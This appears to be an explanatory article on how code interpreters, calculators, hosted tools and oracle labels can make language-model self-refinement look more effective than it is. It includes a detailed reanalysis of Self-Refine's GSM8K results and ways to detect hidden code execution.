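# How code execution can pass for self-refinement gains in evaluations of language models

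## Self-refinement, code execution and the problem of telling them apart

Self-refinement is a prompting technique in which a large language model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft and uses that feedback to revise it, without any retraining. In code execution, the model writes a program, an interpreter outside the model runs it, and the result either serves as the answer or goes back to the model as information. Either technique can raise a model's score on a test, and some systems use both.

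Using self-refinement and code execution together makes the results hard to interpret. A team might compare a baseline answer that the model worked out in words with a revised answer that it produced using a code interpreter. If the revised answer scores higher, the team can't tell from the scores alone whether the revision or the interpreter produced the gain. The interpreter is a confound, meaning a second difference between the two conditions that could itself produce the measured gain.

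### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the method the form that later critics examined. One model, M, does all three jobs, with a different prompt for each. Call the task x. The model first drafts an answer:

y₀ = M(p_draft, x)

It then receives the task and its latest answer, and writes feedback:

fₜ = M(p_feedback, x, yₜ)

Then it writes a new answer, with the task and all the earlier answers and feedback in front of it:

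yₜ₊₁ = M(p_revise, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The subscript t counts the rounds from zero. The commas inside the brackets separate pieces of text that the harness joins end to end. The harness is the software that sends prompts to the model, runs tools and grades answers. Madaan and colleagues keep the whole history in the revision prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

Each prompt holds a few worked examples. The feedback examples identify a particular fault in the draft and propose a concrete change. In one, the draft program adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the revised program uses the formula. Drafting, feedback and revision all happen without running any code.

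Between feedback and revision, the harness checks a stopping rule. The rule can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the model's feedback, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues chose the rule task by task and allowed at most four rounds. If the rule is met after the first feedback, the harness returns the first draft unchanged. Otherwise it normally returns the latest revision. For inventing acronyms, where a new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another, Madaan and colleagues kept the version with the highest score.

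Across seven tasks they reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over the same models' single-pass answers, but the gain on mathematics was no more than 0.2 points in their main results. A refined answer also takes more compute to produce. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, counted three model calls after one round and five after two, compared with one for the draft. This extra compute is a separate confound. A compute-matched baseline controls for it by using the same number of model calls or tokens as the refined condition.

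### Reasoning in words and reasoning in code

Much of the debate about refinement has relied on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers compose the problems. Each takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve it. The test set has 1,319 problems, so each one counts for about 0.08 percentage points of a score.

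When contractors solved a subset of the problems again, they still disagreed on 1.7 per cent, which Cobbe and colleagues took as the share with serious errors or ambiguities. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, later found pervasive label errors in popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen of them. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems in the cleaned versions.

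Language models in 2022 did badly on GSM8K when they had to answer immediately. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got much better results by putting a few worked solutions into the prompt, so that the model wrote out its own steps before answering. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with ordinary prompting, but with a chain of thought it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of Codex, a since-retired OpenAI code model, from 19.7 to 63.1 per cent.

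In a chain of thought, the model still does the arithmetic itself, and models of that generation were unreliable at it. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) shows how the errors compound. If a model gets each addition right nine times in ten, it gets a chain of fifty additions right less than 1 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

One remedy is a calculator that does one sum at a time. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark sums in the text. When the harness reached a marked sum, it computed the value and inserted it after the equals sign in place of the model's own answer. Fixing small bugs in the first version of this calculator raised one set of results by about 1 per cent with no change to the model. Wei and colleagues applied their calculator to the equations in a finished chain of thought and carried each corrected value into the equations that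 followed. In both designs, the model plans the solution in words, and the calculator evaluates only sums written in a form the harness recognises.

In program-aided answering, the model writes its whole solution as a program, and an interpreter runs it to compute the answer. Two versions of this method appeared in November 2022. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) prompted the model with Python examples that had meaningful variable names and no final answers, so that the answer could come only from running the code. Program of Thoughts (PoT), by Chen and colleagues, works in much the same way and can also pass an equation to a Python library that solves it. With Codex on GSM8K, PAL scored 72.0 per cent and PoT scored 71.6 per cent.

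Chen and colleagues set the three arrangements side by side for Codex:

| How Codex answered GSM8K | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 63.1 |
| Chain of thought with a calculator | 65.4 |
| Program run by an interpreter (PoT) | 71.6 |

"Program of Thoughts Prompting" attributes the calculator's small effect to its rigid processing, which misses many of the sums it should correct. That is plausible, but better arithmetic may not explain all of the remaining six points, since a model that writes a program may also lay the problem out differently. GPT-4, a stronger model, also did better with code, scoring 97.2 per cent with PoT and 92.0 per cent when it reasoned in words.

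To make the arithmetic harder, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits, and called this variant GSM-Hard. Codex with a chain of thought fell from 65.6 per cent to 23.1, while PAL fell only from 72.0 to 61.2. They then compared the chains of thought for 25 questions in both versions. In 16 cases the two were nearly identical, so the large numbers had mostly caused errors in the calculation rather than the plan.

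None of these gains involves any refinement. An experimenter who switched from words to code between the draft and the revision could expect to gain several points on GSM8K, and nearly forty on GSM-Hard, even if the feedback were worthless. This is a real possibility because research on self-refinement used code early on. Madaan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on PAL, had the model write its solutions to their mathematics task in Python.

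### What the model knows when it revises

In PAL, the interpreter runs once, at the end, and the model never sees the result. In a refinement loop, the harness can instead run the code before the model revises and show it the results, error messages or test outcomes, which are called execution feedback. For example, a "division by zero" error can alert the model to a bug it might have missed by rereading its program.

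Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for the opposite case, in which the model revises on its own judgement, with no tool, label or outside comment. The definition matters because the word "self" suggests this case even when a loop uses one of these aids. The most troublesome is an oracle label, the known correct answer, which some loops use to decide whether to revise or stop. Such a loop never revises a correct draft, so it cannot make one wrong. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model. When they removed the labels, the gains in their reasoning tests disappeared.

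In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that a study claiming to improve on a model's own drafts should start from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning drafts written with access to the same tools and knowledge as the revision. A tool-matched baseline has the same tools as the refined condition but no refinement. If only the revision can search the web, Kamoi and colleagues class the design as unfair for this purpose, since the model could have searched before drafting.

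They are more lenient about code. They count a design as fair even when only the revision uses an interpreter, because they see no easy way to use one to improve the first answer directly. This argument is easier to accept for programming tasks than for word problems, where PAL and PoT use an interpreter to improve the first answer.

### An order for pens

An invented problem shows how self-refinement can get credit for gains that come from code execution. A school orders 37 boxes of 48 pens, and each pen costs 1.15. The order contains 37 × 48 = 1,776 pens and costs 1,776 × 1.15 = 2,042.40.

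Suppose the model first drafts an answer in words. It plans the solution correctly and splits 37 × 48 into 30 × 48 = 1,440 and 7 × 48 = 326, but the second figure should be 336. It therefore gets 1,766 pens and a total of 2,030.90. The model then reviews and revises the draft, still in words. It correctly confirms the plan of multiplying boxes by pens by price but doesn't notice the arithmetic error, so the revised answer is again 2,030.90.

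Next, let the model start afresh and draft a program:

```
boxes = 37
pens_per_box = 48
price = 1.15
answer = boxes * pens_per_box * price
```

The interpreter returns 2,042.40. Finally, the model reviews this program and revises it. Its feedback is again that the plan is sound, it adds a comment to the code, and the interpreter still returns 2,042.40.

| | In words | As a program |
|---|---|---|
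| Draft | 2,030.90 (wrong) | 2,042.40 (right) |
| Revision | 2,030.90 (wrong) | 2,042.40 (right) |

A study that set a plain chain-of-thought baseline against its complete refined system would compare the top left cell with the bottom right. It would find that a wrong answer had become a right one, and it would credit the revision. Yet revision changed nothing in either column. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the gain splits into two parts:

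program revision − word draft = (program draft − word draft) + (program revision − program draft)

1 = 1 + 0

The whole gain comes from running the multiplication in the interpreter. The model reviewed its work with the same degree of care both times.

Revision could have helped with a different draft. If the program had left out the 48, the interpreter would have returned 42.55 with no error message, because the code would still have been valid Python and the mistake would have been a misinterpretation of the question. Feedback that caught the missing factor would then have corrected the answer, and the improvement would rightly have been credited to refinement.

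Models make both kinds of error in practice. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by LaMDA, a Google model. They judged 46 per cent to be nearly right apart from a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing step, and 54 per cent to contain major errors of understanding or coherence. A code interpreter can fix the calculation errors but not the misunderstandings, so self-refinement would still have many errors to correct even if the arithmetic were perfect. To test whether models do correct them, an experiment must give the same tools to the model that refines its answers and the one that doesn't. Otherwise, it can't show how much of the measured gain would remain without the difference in tools.

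## Where code execution can enter a refinement pipeline, and how to detect it

Experimenters have to know where tools run before they can give both conditions the same ones. Code can run while the model is writing, or when the harness evaluates a draft or revision written as a program. The harness can also run a draft to produce feedback, run several candidates to decide which to keep, and run the final answer to grade it. If a company hosts the model, code can run on the company's servers, where experimenters can't see it.

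### A calculator inside the text

The calculator that Cobbe and colleagues used runs while the model is still writing. Their training solutions repeat calculations between double angle brackets, so a line about the order for pens would contain `<<37*48=1776>>`. During training, these annotations are ordinary text. At test time, once the model has written a well-formed annotation through the equals sign, the harness evaluates `37*48` with Python's `eval` function and inserts the result, 1776. If the evaluation fails or takes too long, the model generates the number itself.

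The finished text looks the same whether or not the calculator ran, so an annotation in a transcript proves only that it could have run. To confirm whether it did, a reader needs the harness code or a log of its calls to `eval`. An experimenter can accidentally bias the comparison between draft and revision by including annotations in the worked examples of the revision prompt but not in those of the draft prompt. Even if the harness keeps the calculator on throughout, the model then writes sums in the required form only when it revises, so only the revision gets corrected arithmetic.

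A calculator improves a model's score less than a code interpreter does. Gao and colleagues report that on GSM8K, an external calculator added 2.3 points to Codex's chain-of-thought score and 1.7 to the score of PaLM, a larger Google model. Running whole programs added 6.4 points for Codex, from 65.6 to 72.0 per cent.

These two gains for Codex start from different baselines. The calculator raised Wei and colleagues' score by 2.3 points, from 63.1 to 65.4 per cent, while Gao and colleagues got 65.6 per cent without one. Two runs of much the same baseline can therefore differ by more than a calculator adds. A study that takes its baseline from another paper could easily miss the effect of a calculator in its own revision step.

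### Programs, and feedback from running them

When the model writes its answer as a program, the interpreter runs the whole program and returns the value of a named variable or the program's printed output. The program stays visible in the transcript. As with the order for pens, running the code spoils the comparison between an answer in words and an answer in code.

If a model is weak at code, drafting in words and revising in code could also hide a real gain from refinement. Gao and colleagues found that chain of thought beat PAL with text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that was weak at code.

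In execution feedback, an interpreter runs the draft, or test code that exercises it, in the middle of the loop. The harness pastes the output into the next prompt, so it is easy to find in a saved revision prompt.

A program's output can be useful feedback even when it is only a number. The faulty pen program that left out the 48 ran without an error and returned 42.55. A model that sees this might notice that a single box of 48 pens costs 55.20, so 37 boxes can't cost less. Without the interpreter, it would have to find the missing factor by rereading the code. Execution feedback therefore undermines any claim that the model corrected itself unaided, even when the draft and the revision are both programs.

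### Choosing and grading answers

Code can also affect the result without the model seeing its output. A stopping rule might end the loop as soon as a program runs without an error, or a selection rule might keep whichever candidate passes the most tests. In either case, the transcript of the winning answer doesn't show that code was used to make the decision.

Chen and colleagues' script for testing Program of Thoughts, *run_gsm8k.py*, has a selection rule of this kind. In one mode, it samples 40 programs per question from Codex, runs them all, discards any that return no usable answer and takes the most common value among the rest. A crashed program is therefore ignored as long as others run. In the other mode, Codex writes a single program, and a crash counts as a wrong answer. Crashes were plausible because two of the nine worked examples in the prompt use an undefined variable.

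A comparison between one draft and the winner of such a vote mixes the effects of revision, extra samples and a filter for broken code. Giving the baseline 40 answers in words would match the number of samples but not the filter, because an answer in words can't crash. Voting also changes the interpreter's apparent contribution. When Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 40 samples, PAL's lead over chain of thought shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4 (80.4 against 78.0 per cent). The log of *run_gsm8k.py* stores the programs and the winning value but not the value each program returned, so counting the programs that dropped out of the vote means running them again.

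A grading script turns the final answer into a value to compare with the correct one. If the script evaluates expressions, it can do arithmetic that the model never did. Suppose a revised answer to the pen problem ends with "37 * 48 * 1.15" and the grader passes this to `eval`. The revision gets full marks, while a draft that attempted the multiplication in words and made a mistake gets none. Reading the grading code is the only way to detect this. On a programming benchmark, the grader has to run the answers, which does no harm if it runs drafts and revisions under the same conditions.

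### Code on the provider's servers

The large providers offer code execution as a tool that the model can use while it prepares a response. They describe it in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, Anthropic's *Code execution tool* and Google's *Code execution*. In late 2026 the arrangements were as follows:

| Provider | What turns code execution on | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `code_interpreter` in the request's list of tools | A `code_interpreter_call` item with the identifier of the container, the sealed environment where the code ran |
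| Anthropic | `code_execution` in the list of tools, or a recent version of the web search or web fetch tool | `server_tool_use` blocks for the commands, separate result blocks, a container identifier and a count of executions |
| Google | Code execution in the request's tool settings | `executableCode` and `codeExecutionResult` parts, and a count of intermediate tokens |

Anthropic's web tools are the easiest case to overlook. They filter search results by running code in an environment that Anthropic's servers set up automatically. A researcher could allow web search, leave code execution off the list of tools, and still get responses from a model with an interpreter. Code execution doesn't show up as a separate charge either, because Anthropic makes it free in requests that include these web tools.

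A hosted tool can also put a refinement loop inside what the harness treats as one draft. OpenAI notes that a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and running it until it succeeds, and Google allows up to five new attempts after an error. With the tool on, the model may have written a program, read an error message and fixed the code before the harness sends its first feedback prompt. Later revisions then have less left to fix, so the measured benefit of feedback may be too low. Comparing the same system with a baseline that lacks the tool would instead overstate the benefit of refinement.

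A model may have the same tools when drafting and revising but use them differently. Claude, Anthropic's model, decides whether a request would benefit from computation, and Anthropic suggests adding an instruction such as "run code to verify this" in borderline cases. A feedback prompt that asks the model to check its arithmetic could have much the same effect. The model might then write its draft without running code and use the interpreter only when revising, even though both requests listed the same tools. In that case the refinement prompt did help, but by getting the model to use the tool, and a direct instruction in the draft prompt might have done that with less computation.

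The same model can have an interpreter when reached through one service and not through another. Anthropic's code execution tool, for example, is unavailable through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which resell access to Claude. Files in a container can also persist from a draft to its revision, and in newer versions of Anthropic's tool, so can the values of Python variables.

Some models run code as part of their reasoning. OpenAI (2025) described its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini as using Python within their chains of thought. Python may therefore have done the arithmetic in such a model's chain of thought, so a study has to state whether Python was available.

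All of this behaviour is documented, but the nearest documented case of a provider running code on a request that permitted none falls short of proof. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, third-party services that pass requests on to models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Four relays returned tool calls although the requests had disabled tools. A tool call is only a request to run something, though, and the researchers didn't execute any. They saw no such calls when they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and the researchers couldn't tell from outside whether this was hidden text or different accounting. The study doesn't show that anyone secretly calculated an answer, but it does show that an intermediary may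 ignore a tool setting, which is a good reason to run evaluations through the official service.

### Four kinds of comparison

Once experimenters know where code ran, they have to decide what their comparison can still show. Kamoi and colleagues sort self-correction experiments into four categories:

| Category | Criterion | What the experiment can show |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same model drafts and revises with the same information | Whether the model can improve its best draft unaided |
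| Oracle | The loop uses information that a real application wouldn't have, such as the correct answer | None of the three things the other rows list |
| Fair-asymmetric | The revision has extra information, and the draft has made as much use of it as it could | Whether outside information helps the model improve its best draft |
| Unfair-asymmetric | The revision has extra information or tools that could have improved the draft but didn't | Whether the finished system beats other methods, given a strong baseline |

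The categories apply to experiments, so a single method can fall into several. In Kamoi and colleagues' scheme, Reflexion, in which a model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again, is fair-asymmetric when an interpreter tests its code. It is an oracle method on a question-answering task where the loop compares each answer with the correct one. They also classify CRITIC and Self-Debug, which use execution feedback, as fair-asymmetric. Their unfair-asymmetric examples include RARR, which searches the web to correct a draft the model wrote without searching.

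That last judgement doesn't suit arithmetic word problems, where an interpreter can improve the first answer, as it does in PAL. GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc* had GPT-4 write calculation code instead of answering directly, and wrong answers on 2,303 word puzzles fell from 253 to 145. An experiment on word problems is therefore unfair-asymmetric by Kamoi and colleagues' own criterion if the model drafts in words and only the revision uses an interpreter.

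The word "intrinsic" needs care for a different reason. It concerns the information available to the model, and the model gets no information from a program that runs once, after the last revision, or from a grader that evaluates an unfinished sum. A study could therefore truthfully report that its model received no outside feedback even if its whole gain came from an interpreter. The requirement that a draft make full use of the available tools catches this case, so it is the safer test.

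### Finding the tool call

The easiest check is to read the prompts and the code. In a Python harness, the obvious things to search for are calls to `eval`, `exec` or `subprocess` and helper functions such as `safe_execute`, which runs the programs in *run_gsm8k.py*. That script's prompt also ends each question with a comment asking for Python code. Comparing the draft request with the revision request, including their worked examples and tool lists, will expose most differences.

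A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it runs code. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for flaws they had planted in medical models. They disabled all its built-in tools and left it one "calculator", which ran whatever code GPT-6 Astra sent, using NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. They explained this, but a reader who saw only the word "calculator" might imagine a much weaker tool.

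The logs can show which of the tools available in the code the model actually used. The same researchers kept every tool call from every run, used a program to pick out calls in which the model tried to look inside the tool, and then read those individually. A refinement study could similarly count tool calls separately for drafts and revisions. A large difference between the two counts would be a warning even if both stages had the same tools.

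Logs can be incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the API returns the output of executed code only when requested. A user on the company's developer forum reported in *Responses API* that requests running in the background lost the output even then. Software between the model and the researcher can also drop records. Symfony's *Anthropic server tools* warns that its library doesn't convert the code execution blocks returned with Anthropic's newer web searches, so a researcher who saved only the converted response could find no trace of code that had run. It is safer to save the raw response and check for results as well as calls. When Claude calls one of the user's own tools alongside code execution, Anthropic sends the code's result in a later response.

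Even a complete log isn't absolute proof that a tool ran. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) raises the possibility that a provider might charge for a tool, skip the call and fabricate the trace. An outside auditor would then have to rely on indirect signs such as timing and the form of the answers.

Turning the tool off is a more direct test. In a local harness, the experimenter can replace the function that runs code with one that always returns an error. With a hosted model, they can remove the tool from the request, along with any web tool that also enables code execution. If the scores fall by more than they vary between repeated runs, the tool was contributing to them. Running both the draft and the revision with and without the tool shows which of them depended on it.

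The size of the drop when the interpreter is turned off is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues tested this with PAL by having Codex write Python and then state the answer itself. Its score on GSM8K was 23.2 per cent, almost 49 points below the 72.0 it reached when the interpreter ran the code. Yet PAL with the interpreter beat ordinary chain of thought by only 6.4 points. Codex could solve most of the problems in words, but it could rarely work out what its code would output. An experimenter who turns off the interpreter should therefore also let the model answer in whatever way works best without one.

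The same test can work question by question. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) made models answer without tools and labelled each task they failed as one that needed a tool. In a refinement study, these labels would show whether the gains come mostly from questions the model can't answer without code. A label based on one attempt is noisy, since a model can fail by chance on a question it usually gets right.

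Researchers who can't see the harness can still test for code execution by giving it arithmetic problems. Ordinary GSM8K questions are weak tests because about half the numbers in them are whole numbers from 0 to 8, according to earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite. In 2022, Codex did far worse on the larger numbers of GSM-Hard when it reasoned in words than when it used PAL, in which the model writes code and an interpreter runs it. Putting large numbers in the worked examples didn't improve its chain-of-thought results. At that time, a series of correct seven-digit calculations would have been good evidence that the system was using a tool.

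A correct answer to a large multiplication is much weaker evidence of code execution now, because a model that reasons at length can do long multiplication in its chain of thought. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes only 49 single-digit products and some addition. Two fifty-digit numbers need 2,500 products, so a model that returns the exact answer after only a few hundred tokens, including hidden reasoning, probably used a tool. If it used tens of thousands of tokens, the answer is little evidence of one. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a tool either, since the model may have had an interpreter and not used it. The experimenter should therefore ask explicitly for code and send the same prompt with the tool on and off.

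Occasionally the digits in an answer suggest that code produced it. Without rounding, the pen program prints 2042.3999999999999 in Python, because a computer can't store 1.15 exactly in binary. A model working in words would be unlikely to write that number. A harness that rounds to two decimal places removes this evidence, which is another reason to keep the raw output.

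## A worked case: Self-Refine on grade-school mathematics

Self-Refine's results on GSM8K are a good place to apply these checks. Madaan and colleagues had models write programs, ran them in an interpreter to get the answers and, in some runs, used the correct answers to guide the loop. They also published more than one version of the results. The work dates from 2023 and mostly concerns OpenAI models that the company has since retired, but other researchers copied its scores into their own tables, where it was easy to leave out details of the set-up.

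### Two versions of one result

In the March 2023 version of Self-Refine, Codex's score on GSM8K rose from 71.3 per cent to 73.2 and then to 76.2 as it refined its answers. That gain of 4.9 points is about 65 of the 1,319 test problems. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Codex was finding and fixing its own mistakes.

In the May 2023 version, by contrast, the main results cover three other OpenAI models, and refinement barely changes their scores. An appendix explains how the mathematics task worked. The model writes each solution as a Python program, in the style of PAL. The harness keeps the program if its answer matches the correct label; otherwise, the model tries to improve it.

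Madaan and colleagues reported results for the three models both with and without this use of labels:

| Model | Draft (%) | Refined without labels (%) | Refined with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

Without labels, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each solved about three more problems out of 1,319, and GPT-3.5 didn't improve. With labels, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, almost exactly as much as Codex had in March. The Codex result therefore belongs with the results in the last column of the table, and it isn't evidence that Codex could improve its answers unaided.

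Labels matter so much because the models were bad at detecting their own errors. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of problems was that everything looked good. If a model approves a wrong program, its feedback identifies nothing to fix. When the harness uses labels, it has already determined that the program is wrong, so the model only has to produce a better one, which it may do by identifying its mistake or just by trying again.

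Madaan and colleagues also observed that mathematics answers improved steadily from round to round. A label-guided loop doesn't change correct answers, so its score can't fall. The final score is the share of problems that the model solved in at least one attempt. Even with useless feedback, the score would rise as long as the model occasionally wrote a correct program by chance.

They later acknowledged this weakness, listing mathematics as a case where Self-Refine doesn't work. They said that improvement depended on label feedback, which they called unrealistic but helpful for identifying bottlenecks. It is fair to use it that way. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that the model could write correct programs for about 64 problems it had first got wrong, but failed to do so unaided because it didn't recognise which drafts needed work.

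### When the programs run

In the main comparison, both the draft and the refined answer are Python programs, and an interpreter computes the result of each. A difference in access to an interpreter therefore doesn't explain the gains of 0 to 0.2 points.

The released code generates and grades solutions in separate steps. One command has the model draft, criticise and revise its solutions, and saves the results to a file. A second command grades that file and produces a report with examples of wrong programs, the feedback on them and the revised versions. Since the answers are programs, the grader has to run them to get a number. The model has finished revising by then, so the output can't affect its revisions.

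Labels complicate this slightly, because the harness has to run a draft to check its answer against the label. Execution therefore helps determine which programs count as finished, but the model still doesn't see what its program returned. The useful information also comes from the label, since running a program shows what it returns but not whether that answer is correct.

When an interpreter computes the answer, some kinds of feedback can't affect the score. Madaan and colleagues illustrate the mathematics task with a problem about how much of her $23 Olivia has left after buying five bagels at $3 each. The model drafts a solution in Python, the feedback is to show the steps, and the revision adds a detailed explanation. If the draft correctly computed 23 − 5 × 3 = 8, the revision also returns 8. The explanation might help a pupil, but a GSM8K grader checks only the final number.

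### Splitting a gain of 10.6 points

The confound appears when someone compares Self-Refine's scores with answers worked out in words. With a chain of thought, Codex scored 65.6 per cent in the tests by Gao and colleagues. Against that baseline, the refined score of 76.2 per cent looks like an improvement of 10.6 points. The score of the unrefined programs, 71.3 per cent, splits the improvement in two:

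refined programs − chain of thought = (draft programs − chain of thought) + (refined programs − draft programs)

76.2 − 65.6 = (71.3 − 65.6) + (76.2 − 71.3)

10.6 = 5.7 + 4.9

More than half of the gain, 5.7 points, comes before the model receives any feedback. This part reflects the move from words to executed programs, including any benefit from laying a problem out as code. The other 4.9 points required the correct answers. If Codex had gained only 0.2 points without those answers, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did, the total would have been 5.9 points, nearly all of it from the programs.

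The exact split depends on which published scores are used. With Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought baseline of 63.1 per cent, the total gain is 13.1 points, of which 8.2 come before refinement. With the 65.6 per cent baseline and PAL's published score of 72.0 per cent for the draft programs, 6.4 points come before refinement and 4.2 after. Programs contribute more than half of the gain in every case.

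An appendix table by Madaan and colleagues makes this kind of comparison easy, because it lists Self-Refine in the same column as Codex with a chain of thought and a 6-billion-parameter model by Cobbe and colleagues that answered in words. Madaan and colleagues attribute the chain-of-thought score of 65.6 per cent to Wei and colleagues, although the figure matches the later test by Gao and colleagues. The gap between that score and the 75.1 per cent listed for Self-Refine with ChatGPT combines the effects of a different model, a different way of answering and the refinement. Madaan and colleagues also included PAL scores for the same models, which are much better baselines.

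Another of their mathematics experiments used two models. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, scored 24.2 per cent by itself. When Vicuna wrote the drafts and ChatGPT did the feedback and revision, the score rose to 40.5 per cent. Madaan and colleagues called this promising, but ChatGPT's own drafts scored 74.8 per cent, so giving it the problems directly would have worked far better. Some of the improvement presumably came from ChatGPT being better at mathematics.

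### Scores that disagree

The PAL baselines raise a problem of their own, because the appendix table doesn't agree with the main results:

| Model | Main results: draft → refined without labels (%) | Appendix: PAL → Self-Refine (%) | Difference in the appendix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | not listed | 52.0 → 55.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 → 64.1 | 56.8 → 62.4 | 5.6 |
| ChatGPT | 74.8 → 75.0 | 74.2 → 75.1 | 0.9 |
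| GPT-4 | 92.9 → 93.1 | 93.3 → 94.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-3.5 shows the largest discrepancy. Its refined score in the appendix, 62.4 per cent, is lower than its unrefined score in the main results. The two baselines differ by 7.3 points, which is more than any gain from refinement in either set of results. For GPT-4, the PAL score of 93.3 per cent is higher than the refined score of 93.1 per cent in the main results, so a reader who compared scores across the two sets would conclude that refinement had slightly lowered the score.

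The differences in the appendix are closer in size to the May version's gains with labels than to its gains without them, which suggests that labels were involved. But the appendix scores don't match the label-guided scores. GPT-4's 94.5 per cent is above the 93.8 per cent it reached with labels, and GPT-3.5's 62.4 per cent is well below its 68.9. Separate runs, different prompts or different model versions could have contributed, as could random variation. According to the instructions for the acronym task, results change from run to run because the code samples the model's output with some randomness.

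Madaan and colleagues also get one gain wrong. They give GPT-4's improvement with labels as 0.7 points, but its score rose from 92.9 to 93.8 per cent, a gain of 0.9, and rounding can't account for the difference. They appear to have subtracted 93.1 per cent, the score after refinement without labels, although they measured the other two models' gains from the draft. The error is only 0.2 points, but that is as much as GPT-4 gained from refinement without labels.

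A refinement gain from this work is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same set of results. The appendix comparison needs caution because it pairs Self-Refine with a PAL score that may come from a separate run. The same caution applies to the largest advantage Madaan and colleagues claimed in mathematics.

### The lead over Self-Correct

Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine beat an earlier method, Self-Correct, by 9.8 points on GSM8K (55.7 per cent to 45.9). They said they had used the same GPT-3 base model and settings for both.

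Unlike Self-Refine, Self-Correct trains a second model, the corrector, to repair the first model's drafts. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) left the drafting model unchanged and sampled many solutions to each training problem. They scored each solution 1 if it ran and produced the right answer, and 0 otherwise. They then paired wrong solutions with right ones, favouring similar pairs, and trained the corrector to turn the wrong solution into the right one. The corrector for the GPT-3 experiments had 1.3 billion parameters, against roughly 175 billion for GPT-3.

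Self-Correct also wrote and ran Python programs, so code execution is not an obvious explanation for any of Self-Refine's lead over it. In one of Self-Correct's examples, the problem is to find how many hours Jennifer spends grooming her two dachshunds in 30 days if she spends 20 minutes a day on each. The draft program multiplies 20 by 2 and by 30 and returns 1,200, which is the number of minutes. The corrector adds a line that divides by 60, and the program returns 20. The interpreter did the arithmetic correctly both times, so the improvement came from the correction.

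Both methods therefore had an interpreter, and its presence can't explain the 9.8 points. The quality of the drafts is a much better candidate. In the appendix table by Madaan and colleagues, PAL with GPT-3 scores 52.0 per cent with no refinement at all. That is already 6.1 points above Self-Correct's final score. Self-Correct started much lower, from drafts that scored 36.8 per cent:

| Method with GPT-3 | Draft (%) | Final answer (%) | Gain (points) |
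|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Correct | 36.8 | 45.9 | 9.1 |
| Self-Refine, taking PAL as the draft | 52.0 | 55.7 | 3.7 |

Self-Refine's lead then splits into the difference between the drafts and the difference between the gains:

55.7 − 45.9 = (52.0 − 36.8) + (3.7 − 9.1)

9.8 = 15.2 − 5.4

On these figures, Self-Refine's drafts scored 15.2 points higher than Self-Correct's, but its revision step added 5.4 points less. Having fewer wrong drafts to fix explains only part of that shortfall, because Self-Refine's gain corresponds to 8 per cent of its wrong drafts, compared with 14 per cent for Self-Correct.

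This calculation assumes that Self-Refine's drafts were about as good as PAL's, which is likely, since Madaan and colleagues followed PAL in writing solutions as Python. It also assumes that the two teams used comparable versions of GPT-3, whose versions can differ widely in performance. Welleck and colleagues obtained their 45.9 per cent with an instruction-following version, while the drafts of an older version scored only 7.0 per cent.

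It is unclear why two sets of programs from supposedly the same model differ by 15 points. One possible reason is the prompts, since Self-Correct's examples are terse programs with variables called a, b and c, while PAL's use meaningful names. If the prompts caused the gap, the comparison would mostly show that PAL's way of writing a first draft was better, not that feedback helped.

The comparison also depends on whether the correct answers were used. In their GPT-3 experiments, Welleck and colleagues applied the corrector only to wrong drafts, which they needed the correct answers to identify. If Madaan and colleagues used the same settings, as they said, their 55.7 per cent needed the correct answers too. A smaller experiment with GPT-Neo, an open model of 1.3 billion parameters, shows how much this can matter. Drafts scored 8.6 per cent. The corrector raised this to 24.2 per cent when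 applied only to wrong drafts and to 21.3 per cent when applied to all drafts. The difference of about 3 points comes from correct drafts that the corrector made wrong, about a third of all the correct drafts.

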